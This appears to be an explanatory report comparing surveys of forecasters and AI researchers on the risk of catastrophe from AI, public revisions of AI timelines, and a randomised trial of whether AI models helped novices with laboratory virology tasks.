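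The surveys are more useful for showing how forecasters' estimates of catastrophe depend on the pace of AI progress. Forecasters who are asked to assume faster progress usually raise their estimates severalfold, but the estimates of skeptical groups stay far below those of worried groups.

### A pilot study of faster AI progress

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Ten superforecasters and eight experts estimated how likely AI was to speed up its own development, and what would happen to society if it did. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, and five had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine learning research.

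The first part of the study was about "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean AI was progressing three times as fast.

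The superforecasters' median estimate was 8% and the experts' was 20%. When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 18% and 20.5%, so the two groups almost agreed. High scores on RE-Bench, whose machine learning problems take people about a day, would have been much less informative, because many participants already expected AI to master the test by 2027. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario at this point".

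The second part covered extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%.

Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Both groups raised their estimates by similar ratios, so the gap in percentage points grew. For example, if both tripled their estimates, 0.5% would become 1.5% and 18% would become 54%.

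Agreeing about the chance of acceleration would not narrow the gap much either. Suppose a superforecaster gives an extreme event a 0.5% chance and thinks it can happen only if AI progress triples. Raising the chance of that acceleration from 8% to 18% would multiply the estimate by 2.25, to about 1.1%. If the event could also happen without the acceleration, the estimate would rise by less. The experts' 18% estimate would still be about 16 times as high.

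The participants' written reasons suggest that the two groups imagined different futures. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided about this. Superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such extreme events, because of technical and physical limits and because people would intervene. They gave energy consumption only a 0.35% chance of doubling within a year before 2045, since power stations and distribution networks take so long to build. A few thought only nuclear fusion could make it possible. Someone who expects AI to run factories in space that build solar panels and copies of themselves would reject these limits.

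The pilot's superforecasters gave a median of 0.15% for extinction by 2100, lower than the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%. This is weak evidence that superforecasters had become less worried, because the organisers asked for an intuitive impression of the risk rather than a detailed forecast. METR warned that some of the pilot's medians were fragile because the few participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

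### What LEAP's experts said about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger survey, Wave 9 of LEAP, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and asked its panel about AI catastrophe using almost the same definition as the XPT.

Participants also answered on the assumption that AI progress by the end of 2030 matched LEAP's slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, or its rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans. The medians without an assumption come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These are the experts' medians:

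| AI catastrophe by | No assumption | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. The difference is probably smaller over longer periods because AI that develops slowly until 2030 still has decades to become dangerous.

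Suppose an expert whose answers matched these medians became certain of rapid progress, with AI able to do everything the best humans can by 2030. Their estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe this century would double from 5% to 10%, but they would still consider it unlikely.

The assumption seems to have changed the experts' view of AI in particular, rather than making them more pessimistic in general. With rapid progress, their median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, they attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI's part was 2%, the total was about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. Both 5% figures are approximate because they come from subtracting medians.

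In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

Experts and superforecasters on the panel both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

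### What superforecasters said about smaller disasters

The Institute's summary of Wave 9 gives experts' median estimates for AI catastrophe but not superforecasters'. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because superforecasters gave the lowest estimates in 2022 and were the most wrong about AI benchmarks.

The summary does include their forecast for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Both superforecasters and experts thought that, if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. The superforecasters' answers therefore imply about an 18% chance by 2031 and 35% by 2035. Panelists most often expected the cause to be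 a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

Superforecasters were therefore somewhat more likely than experts to expect serious harm from AI. This is consistent with a low estimate of catastrophe, because a catastrophe would have to kill about 800 million people, while 50 deaths would be enough to count as serious harm. The XPT had no similar question, so the 70% isn't evidence that superforecasters have become more worried.

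It does affect how they should react if the event happens. The superforecasters in the study by McCaslin and colleagues said that concrete harm caused by AI would be especially informative about extinction. But people who already expect something can't consistently treat it as very surprising news. If X is extinction and E is the harmful event, then:

P(X|E) ≤ P(X) ÷ P(E)

After the event, a forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction can be at most their original estimate divided by the chance they gave the event. If they gave the event a 70% chance of happening by 2050, learning only that it happened by then can multiply their estimate by at most 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4. An early event could raise it more, by a factor of up to about 5.7 if they gave it an 18% chance of happening by 2031.

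### The estimates since 2022

The table brings together the main published estimates. They are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Date | Group | Event | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | XPT superforecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | None | 2.13% |
| 2022 | XPT AI experts | AI catastrophe by 2100 | None | 12% |
| 2022 | XPT superforecasters | AI extinction by 2100 | None | 0.38% |
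| 2022 | XPT AI experts | AI extinction by 2100 | None | 3% |
| 2022 | Samotsvety forecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI by 2070 | 38% (group aggregate) |
| 2022–23 | XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | AGI by 2070 | 1% |
| 2022–23 | XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | AGI by 2070 | 6% |
| 2022–23 | Experts in the conditional-trees study | AI extinction by 2100 | None | 17% (average) |
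| 2023 | Good Judgment superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | None | 1% |
| 2023 | Skeptics in the XPT follow-up | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | None | 0.12% |
| 2023 | Concerned group in the XPT follow-up | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | None | 20% |
| 2025 | Pilot study superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | None | 0.15% (intuitive impression) |
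| 2025 | Pilot study superforecasters | Each of four extreme events | None | Under 0.5% |
| 2025 | Pilot study experts | Each of four extreme events | None | Over 18% |
| 2026 | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe by 2100 | None | 5% |
| 2026 | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Slow progress by 2030 | 2% |
| 2026 | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 10% |
| 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | AI event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050 | None | 70% |
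| 2026 | LEAP experts | AI event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050 | None | 62% |
| 2026 | Four AI models | AI catastrophe by 2100 | None | 12.3% |

The last row comes from a system that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026 to collect forecasts from leading AI models. The models' median forecast was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, and it was higher than the LEAP experts' median for every date. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

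The models also estimated a higher risk when they assumed faster progress. Each predicted the best AI system's score on an index of AI capabilities six months later. When a model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose, typically by a factor of 1.42. An AI agent had recently matched superforecasters on a test of short-run forecasting, but that is weak evidence that AI forecasts for 2100 are accurate. The models' estimates also can't show whether any human forecaster became more worried.

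### Different people

The closest match in the table is between the two expert groups' estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100. The groups used almost identical definitions, but the median was 12% among the XPT's AI experts in 2022 and 5% among LEAP's experts in 2026. When LEAP's experts assumed rapid progress, their median was 10%, still below the 12% that the XPT's experts gave without any such assumption.

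The two panels differed, which may explain why the estimate fell after four years in which AI beat expectations. The XPT had only about 30 AI experts, while LEAP's much larger panel includes economists and policy researchers. The XPT also seems to have drawn more of its experts from effective altruism, and a panel with fewer people from that movement would probably give lower estimates even if nobody had changed their mind.

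A group's risk estimate can depend heavily on who its members are. Eleven members of Samotsvety, the forecasting group that had underestimated progress on MATH, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, using much the same definition of AGI as the XPT's closing survey. Their aggregate was 38%, with individual answers from 4% to 98%. Excluding the six who had been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining lowered the aggregate to 23%.

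The XPT's superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% on a similar assumption. Part of that difference arises because an existential catastrophe is broader than extinction and can include AI permanently taking control of the world while most people survive. But the choice of skilled forecasters can clearly change an estimate far more than assuming AGI is certain, which raised the risk implied by the XPT superforecasters' answers from 0.225% to 1%.

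### Different questions

Surveys also disagree about less extreme events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see the group's views in between. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Such outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

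These answers are difficult to reconcile with LEAP's. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be 10% if they always happened together and about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a harmful event by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031. That implies only about a 16% chance by 2031, although 50 deaths would have been enough to count.

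Both groups could be right only if most of the 18 risks were closely connected, or if the Delphi experts counted losses that LEAP would not. For example, LEAP required an AI-driven event, which might exclude gradual harm from false information. The Delphi study's much higher numbers are not evidence that estimates have risen since the XPT, because the XPT's definition of catastrophe required more than 800 million deaths.

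Comparing estimates of extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe causes a similar problem. If a forecaster becomes much more worried about AI taking control but expects it to leave most people alive, their estimate of existential catastrophe might rise under Carlsmith's definition. It would not rise in the XPT, LEAP or the 2023 follow-up, which did not count that outcome.

Comparing two answers from the same survey avoids much of this, because the same people answer both versions of the question. The XPT superforecasters' answers imply that extinction was about nine times as likely with AGI by 2070 as without it, and the experts' answers imply a factor of six. LEAP's experts thought catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. These ratios are fairly close, even though the surveys covered different events and used different assumptions, and the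 groups' overall estimates were far apart.

These ratios suggest that both skeptical and worried forecasters believe the pace of progress matters. But they are based on answers about imagined futures, so they don't measure whether forecasters change their estimates when the news arrives.

### How large a rise to expect

The calculation from the XPT's closing survey shows roughly what a consistent response would be. If superforecasters now put the chance of AGI by 2070 at between 40% and 80%, their median estimate for extinction would rise from 0.225% to between 0.47% and 0.82%.

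The pilot study's 0.15% is below all of these figures, but ten people are too few for a precise test. Suppose the ten were a random sample of superforecasters, the logarithms of all superforecasters' estimates follow a bell curve, and about two-thirds of those estimates are within a factor of ten of their median. The pilot's result would then favour no change over a rise to 0.47% by only about 2 to 1, and over a rise to 0.82% by about 6 to 1. Even these ratios overstate the pilot's evidence, since its participants gave a quick impression while the XPT's had months to think.

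A rise to 0.82% is also the stronger prediction, since it assumes superforecasters have become quite confident that AGI will arrive by 2070, under a definition that includes physical work. The pilot is therefore some evidence against a large rise, but it provides very little evidence about a doubling.

No equivalent formula exists for AI catastrophe, because the published closing-survey answers are about extinction. If the superforecasters' median estimate for catastrophe rose by the same ratio as for extinction, it would go from 2.13% to between 4.5% and 7.8%. The increase could easily be smaller, because the arrival of AGI might matter less for catastrophe than for extinction. Less advanced AI might be able to help kill a tenth of humanity, for instance in a war or a pandemic.

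This gives a rough standard for judging superforecasters' answers in LEAP. A median near 2% would suggest little response to faster progress, while one near 6% would be about what the earlier answers implied. But the XPT and LEAP recruited their superforecasters separately, so a difference of a few percentage points could come from differences in who took part.

### Nobody has repeated the 2022 question

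No published study appears to have asked the XPT's participants again for their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from 2025, scored only the forecasts they had made in 2022.

The 2023 follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) came closest to testing whether skeptics raised their estimates. All 11 of its skeptics had taken part in the XPT, and their median estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. But the follow-up defined catastrophe more broadly than the XPT did, and it ended in May 2023, before most of the progress that proved the 2022 forecasts wrong.

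LEAP can survey the same people more than once, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it repeated its question about AI's impact on society. Asking the Wave 9 questions again would produce the first large matched panel on AI catastrophe, though it would not capture any change before May 2026.

McCaslin and colleagues proposed another test. Their superforecasters had said how much various events would change their estimates of extinction risk. The first questions about whether those events happened will have answers in 2030, and researchers could then check whether the forecasters changed their minds as they had expected to. Only eight superforecasters answered most of the questions, so even a complete follow-up would be small.

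The best available test would be to ask the 78 superforecasters who answered the XPT's closing survey the same questions again, in the same wording. The organisers already have each person's estimates of human extinction from AI, of AGI by 2070, and of extinction if AGI arrives, so they could see who had raised which estimate. Comparing medians could miss these changes, because a median can stay the same while many individuals change their estimates. For example, if five people estimated 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 5%, the two most worried could double their estimates and the median would still be 0.4%.

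Asking all three questions matters because an overall risk estimate can stay the same when two changes cancel out. For example, a superforecaster with the median views in 2022 would have given a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 0.225% risk of extinction. If that person now gives AGI a 60% chance and still puts the risk without AGI at about 0.11%, they could keep the overall risk at 0.225% only by lowering their estimate of extinction given AGI from 1% to about 0.3%. A new survey could show whether they had come to think AGI was that much safer or had just never revisited their old estimate.

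## AI researchers' surveys and skeptics who revised in public

After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, AI researchers expected human-level AI much sooner than they had before, but their estimates of the chance of disaster did not rise. Some forecasters and commentators have also publicly moved their predicted dates earlier. The best-documented of them already expected very advanced AI within a decade or so, so they are a poor guide to how people react when they stop believing that progress will be slow.

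### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and keeps its questions nearly identical between rounds. The 2024 results are in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The 2022 and 2023 rounds are especially useful to compare because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them. The first ran from June to August 2022, about when the XPT began, and had 738 respondents. The second ran in October 2023 and had 2,778.

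In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the two rounds with each other and with the 2016 survey. They defined human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They separately asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. They gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome.

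| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of human-level AI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, average | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents giving such an outcome at least 10% | not given | 48% | 38% |
| Chance of an extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
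| Respondents who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

AI researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, which cut the expected wait from about 38 years to 24.

Forecasts for particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, researchers expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date came forward by one year. Because the surveys were a year apart, a task whose expected date moved from 2032 to 2031 would go from ten years away to eight.

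In 2023, the researchers thought AI would produce a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could develop publishable theorems or solve a long-standing unsolved mathematical problem.

Estimates of the chance of disaster did not rise as forecast dates for human-level AI moved earlier. The median stayed at 5%, while the average and the share of respondents giving at least 10% both fell. In both 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

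Researchers' attitudes to safety changed mostly between 2016 and 2022, when their forecast dates barely moved. The share who wanted more priority for safety research rose by 19 percentage points, and the median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome halved. Between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast dates moved much earlier, that share rose by two points and the median probability didn't change. Something other than shorter timelines must explain most of the earlier change.

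### Why the median could stay at 5%

Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, and then asked how good or bad its long-run effect would be. The answers are therefore estimates of the danger *if* such AI arrives. A researcher who becomes more confident that it will arrive, or expects it earlier, does not necessarily have a reason to change that answer, so the stable median does not by itself show that researchers failed to respond to news.

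For example, suppose a researcher sees a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if human-level AI ever exists. If they went from a 20% chance that it will exist to certainty, their overall estimate of that outcome would rise from 1% to 5%, but their survey answer would still be 5%.

The result does bear on another argument, that AI is more dangerous if it arrives earlier because people have less time to prepare. If many researchers had been persuaded by this in 2023, their conditional estimates should have risen. Either they gave the argument little weight or they had found other reasons for optimism, such as governments' new interest in AI.

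AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly, without telling people to assume human-level AI. According to *2022 ai expert survey results*, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment from AI was 5%. When the question specified that the cause was people's failure to control AI, the median was 10%, even though that is only one way for AI to cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, with only about 150 or 160 in each group, and the wording may have brought a particular danger to mind.

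The medians on the direct questions were again 5% or 10% in 2023. These questions had no deadline, so the answers depend less on timing than answers to the XPT's question about 2100. Someone who always thought human-level AI would come eventually could move its date from 2060 to 2047 without changing their estimate of the chance that it ever causes extinction. AI Impacts first asked a version limited to the next hundred years in 2023, so there is no 2022 answer to compare it with.

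### What changes when the respondents change

AI Impacts surveyed a new set of AI researchers in each round, so comparing the rounds can show a change in their average opinion but not which researchers changed their minds. Even the change in the average could come from a different mix of respondents, because AI Impacts invited researchers from two conferences in 2022 and added three more conferences and a journal in 2023.

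That expansion probably explains little of the 13-year move, because respondents from the original two conferences made up 58% of the 2023 sample and had very similar opinions to the full sample. The wording of the questions doesn't seem to explain it either. Half of the respondents estimated the chance of human-level AI by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which given chances would be reached. In 2023, the 50% date was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second. Even 34 years was shorter than the combined figure from 2022.

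The evidence that worry fell is weaker. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. That drop is about four times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it if both groups were random samples. But 179 of the 738 people in the 2022 survey did not answer this question, whereas nearly everyone did in 2023. If all 179 would have answered less than 10%, the 2022 figure would have been 36% and there would have been no fall. That assumption is extreme, but some of the people who left the survey early may well have been unworried.

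Critics have focused on the level of the estimates rather than on how they changed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those already concerned about AI had more reason to respond.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods answers part of the concern about who chose to respond. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so committed campaigners can't have produced the figure.

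However, the median was 5% among people who had barely considered the question, and some of them may have used 5% to mean "unlikely but possible". Such an answer would probably stay the same whatever AI achieved. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliarity with very small probabilities may have affected respondents' answers, although their technical training should help. They also found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates.

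A 2019 survey shows how much a matched panel could add. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports responses from a new sample of researchers and from people who had also taken the 2016 survey. The new sample expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2060, close to the 2058 that the same paper gives for 2016. But among the returning respondents, the aggregate date appears to have moved from 2062 to 2076. Comparing only the two separate samples would have suggested that almost nobody had changed their mind, missing this apparent 14-year shift toward slower progress.

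More recent surveys have not continued the comparison. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) drew on a sample that AI Impacts describes as 53% larger than its own 2023 sample, but had a response rate of 4%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

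The apparently large change from 2023, when 35% of the AI Impacts respondents thought slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, is hard to interpret because the questions and samples differ. People can also want a slowdown because they fear unemployment or false information, without thinking that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

### People who changed their forecasts in public

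Statements by named people avoid the problem of changing samples if both the old and new views are on record. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of view on November 13, 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

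A major reason for Patel's revision was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics. The skeptics in the 2023 follow-up to the XPT had considered similar evidence and expected it to barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The two reactions are compatible because Patel was revising a date, not an estimate of risk.

The forecasting group Sentinel made a smaller change of the same kind, moving its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

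Moving the expected arrival of superhuman AI from 2031 to 2028 matters a great deal to a government or company making plans, but much less to an estimate of extinction by 2100, because both dates are long before that deadline. In the XPT's closing survey, the superforecasters' answers implied about 0.02 percentage points of extra extinction risk for each additional year after AGI, so arriving three years earlier would add only 0.06 points. Sentinel's members may think the danger per year is much higher, but their old date shows that they hadn't been relying on slow progress to delay superhuman AI past 2100.

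The most informative reaction would come from someone who gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance in 2022, as the median XPT superforecaster did, and now thinks it almost certain. That person has lost a reason for confidence, the belief that AGI was unlikely, which neither Patel nor Sentinel ever had.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, also went back and scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he concludes that his forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low.

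Todd also compared other groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's assessment is harsher than that of Epoch AI, which found forecasts for 2025 about right on most benchmarks, but Todd's period also includes most of 2026.

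His case shows that people who expect fast progress can still be surprised by its speed, but it is not an example of a risk skeptic changing sides.

Other researchers still doubt the fastest scenarios. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that AI would improve itself explosively.

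Company researchers may know more about the latest systems, but they chose to work at companies that are betting on rapid progress. The interviews took place only once, so they show that researchers disagreed but not whether anyone changed their mind. They also predate the mathematical results that Patel found persuasive.

Even among these 25 people, who disagreed about pace, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A researcher can doubt that an explosion is likely and still think it would be terrible.

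### Why public reversals are a biased sample

The number of announcements like these doesn't show that most skeptics have changed their minds, because those who have are the ones with something new to write about. Croxton's headline, for example, is an admission of error. Skeptics who still hold their 2022 views may see no reason to publish them again, and editors may see even less reason to print them.

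Suppose there are 100 prominent skeptics and ten of them change their minds. Eight of those ten write about it, but only nine of the other 90 publish anything on the subject. A reader who collects all 17 statements will find that 47% of them are reversals, although only 10% of the skeptics changed their minds.

Public statements can also undercount the skeptics who changed their minds. Admitting a mistake is embarrassing, and people whose reputation or income depends on a position may revise it privately and stop talking about the subject. The true share who changed could therefore be higher or lower than it appears from public statements.

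Changed views about the pace of AI progress are also easier to notice than changed views about its danger. Once 2026 ends, other people can point out that a forecast of what AI would do by then was wrong, but an estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 can't be checked within its author's working life. A skeptic who has gone from 0.4% to 1% has more than doubled their estimate, but still thinks extinction very unlikely and has little reason to announce the change.

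## How forecasters changed biological risk estimates after a direct test

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same forecasters twice about the risk of a deadly disease outbreak caused by people. The results therefore don't depend on different people answering each time, or on who chooses to announce a change of mind. Between the two surveys, the forecasters learned that AI had helped novices with laboratory work less than most of them had expected. More of them lowered their risk estimates than raised them, but nearly half changed nothing and the median fell only slightly.

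### What experts said would raise the risk

The Institute had already asked a different group how AI progress would affect this danger. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then repeated the question under 13 assumptions about what language models could do by early 2026.

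The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or one such epidemic about every 330 years if the risk stayed constant. When the experts assumed that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, the median rose to 1.5%, or one epidemic about every 67 years. Some other assumed capabilities had effects of similar size, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

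These numbers are consistent only if the experts thought AI was unlikely to do so well so soon. Someone whose answers matched the medians could have given AI at most a 20% chance of passing by early 2026, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If they gave it 10%, their estimate for a world where AI failed the test would be about 0.17%. Such a person's overall estimate depended on expecting slow progress, and giving up that expectation would have raised it fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%.

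In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most experts expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team. The Institute thought AI had probably reached another of the capabilities too, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

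In July 2025 TIME reported the study under a headline suggesting that current AI could make pandemics five times more likely. That would follow if the experts had kept to their conditional estimates, but nobody had yet asked them for new estimates after AI passed the test. The Institute told TIME that it planned to survey them again to see whether they had raised their estimates. It does not appear to have published any results.

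### Still 0.3% after AI passed the test

Later in 2025 the Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about a similar danger. It asked how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median of 0.3%, the same as the experts had given before AI matched the virologists.

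If these 77 people had shared the earlier experts' view of what the test meant, their median should have been nearer 1.5%, or higher, because an event could now count on damage alone. The two groups aren't a matched panel, so comparing them can't show that anyone failed to update as promised. The new respondents may have considered the virology test less important from the start, and some may not have known that AI had passed it.

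Protective measures could explain some of the difference. The experts Williams and colleagues surveyed had also estimated the risk if AI let half of non-experts make live influenza virus. Their estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. AI companies had introduced some safeguards by mid-2025, but TIME reported in July that DNA sellers still had no legal duty to screen.

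### A trial with 153 novices

A model's high score on a virology test doesn't show that an untrained person can use its advice in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's abilities in biology, directly tested whether novices can in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

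The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, related to making a virus, within eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Before learning the results, the 77 forecasters had predicted much higher success rates. These are their medians:

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
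| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with AI had four successes, whereas a success rate of 27% would have meant about 21. The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. These groups were small, but when Parry and colleagues randomly resampled the answers, the order stayed the same more than three-quarters of the time.

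The superforecasters had underestimated AI on all four XPT benchmark questions, and here they overestimated it less than the experts did. A general tendency to expect less from AI would explain both results, though a single trial can't establish that. The virologists mostly misjudged novices rather than AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

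The trial is stronger evidence about how few novices would succeed than about how much AI helped them. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters' overall medians implied a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval. Like the forecasters, Hong and colleagues had overestimated how many novices would succeed, planning the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

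Some results also suggested that AI helped a little. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks (the core three and two others). In an analysis they devised after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But over the weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

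### How the risk estimates changed

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised downwards, but by their own count only 40% did.

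The shift was probably not just noise from people answering the same question twice. If the 35 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 26 to 9 would happen only about once in 170 surveys.

It is less certain that the trial caused all of the change. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, and their estimates moved closer together. But if everyone had only moved towards the middle of the group, about as many estimates should have risen as fallen. Other news about AI and biology during those three months could also have had some effect.

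Surprise at the results doesn't explain much of the pattern either. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial were most accurate, six lowered their risk estimate, eight left it unchanged and one raised it, almost the same proportions as in the whole group. Their median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. With only 15 people, though, a real difference from the whole group would be easy to miss.

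The forecasters had good reasons not to cut their estimates of an outbreak further. The risk depends on whether a novice can do the laboratory work, but also on whether anyone tries to cause an outbreak and whether a virus spreads once released. The question also covered laboratory accidents, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about accidents among professionals. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than their estimates of an outbreak.

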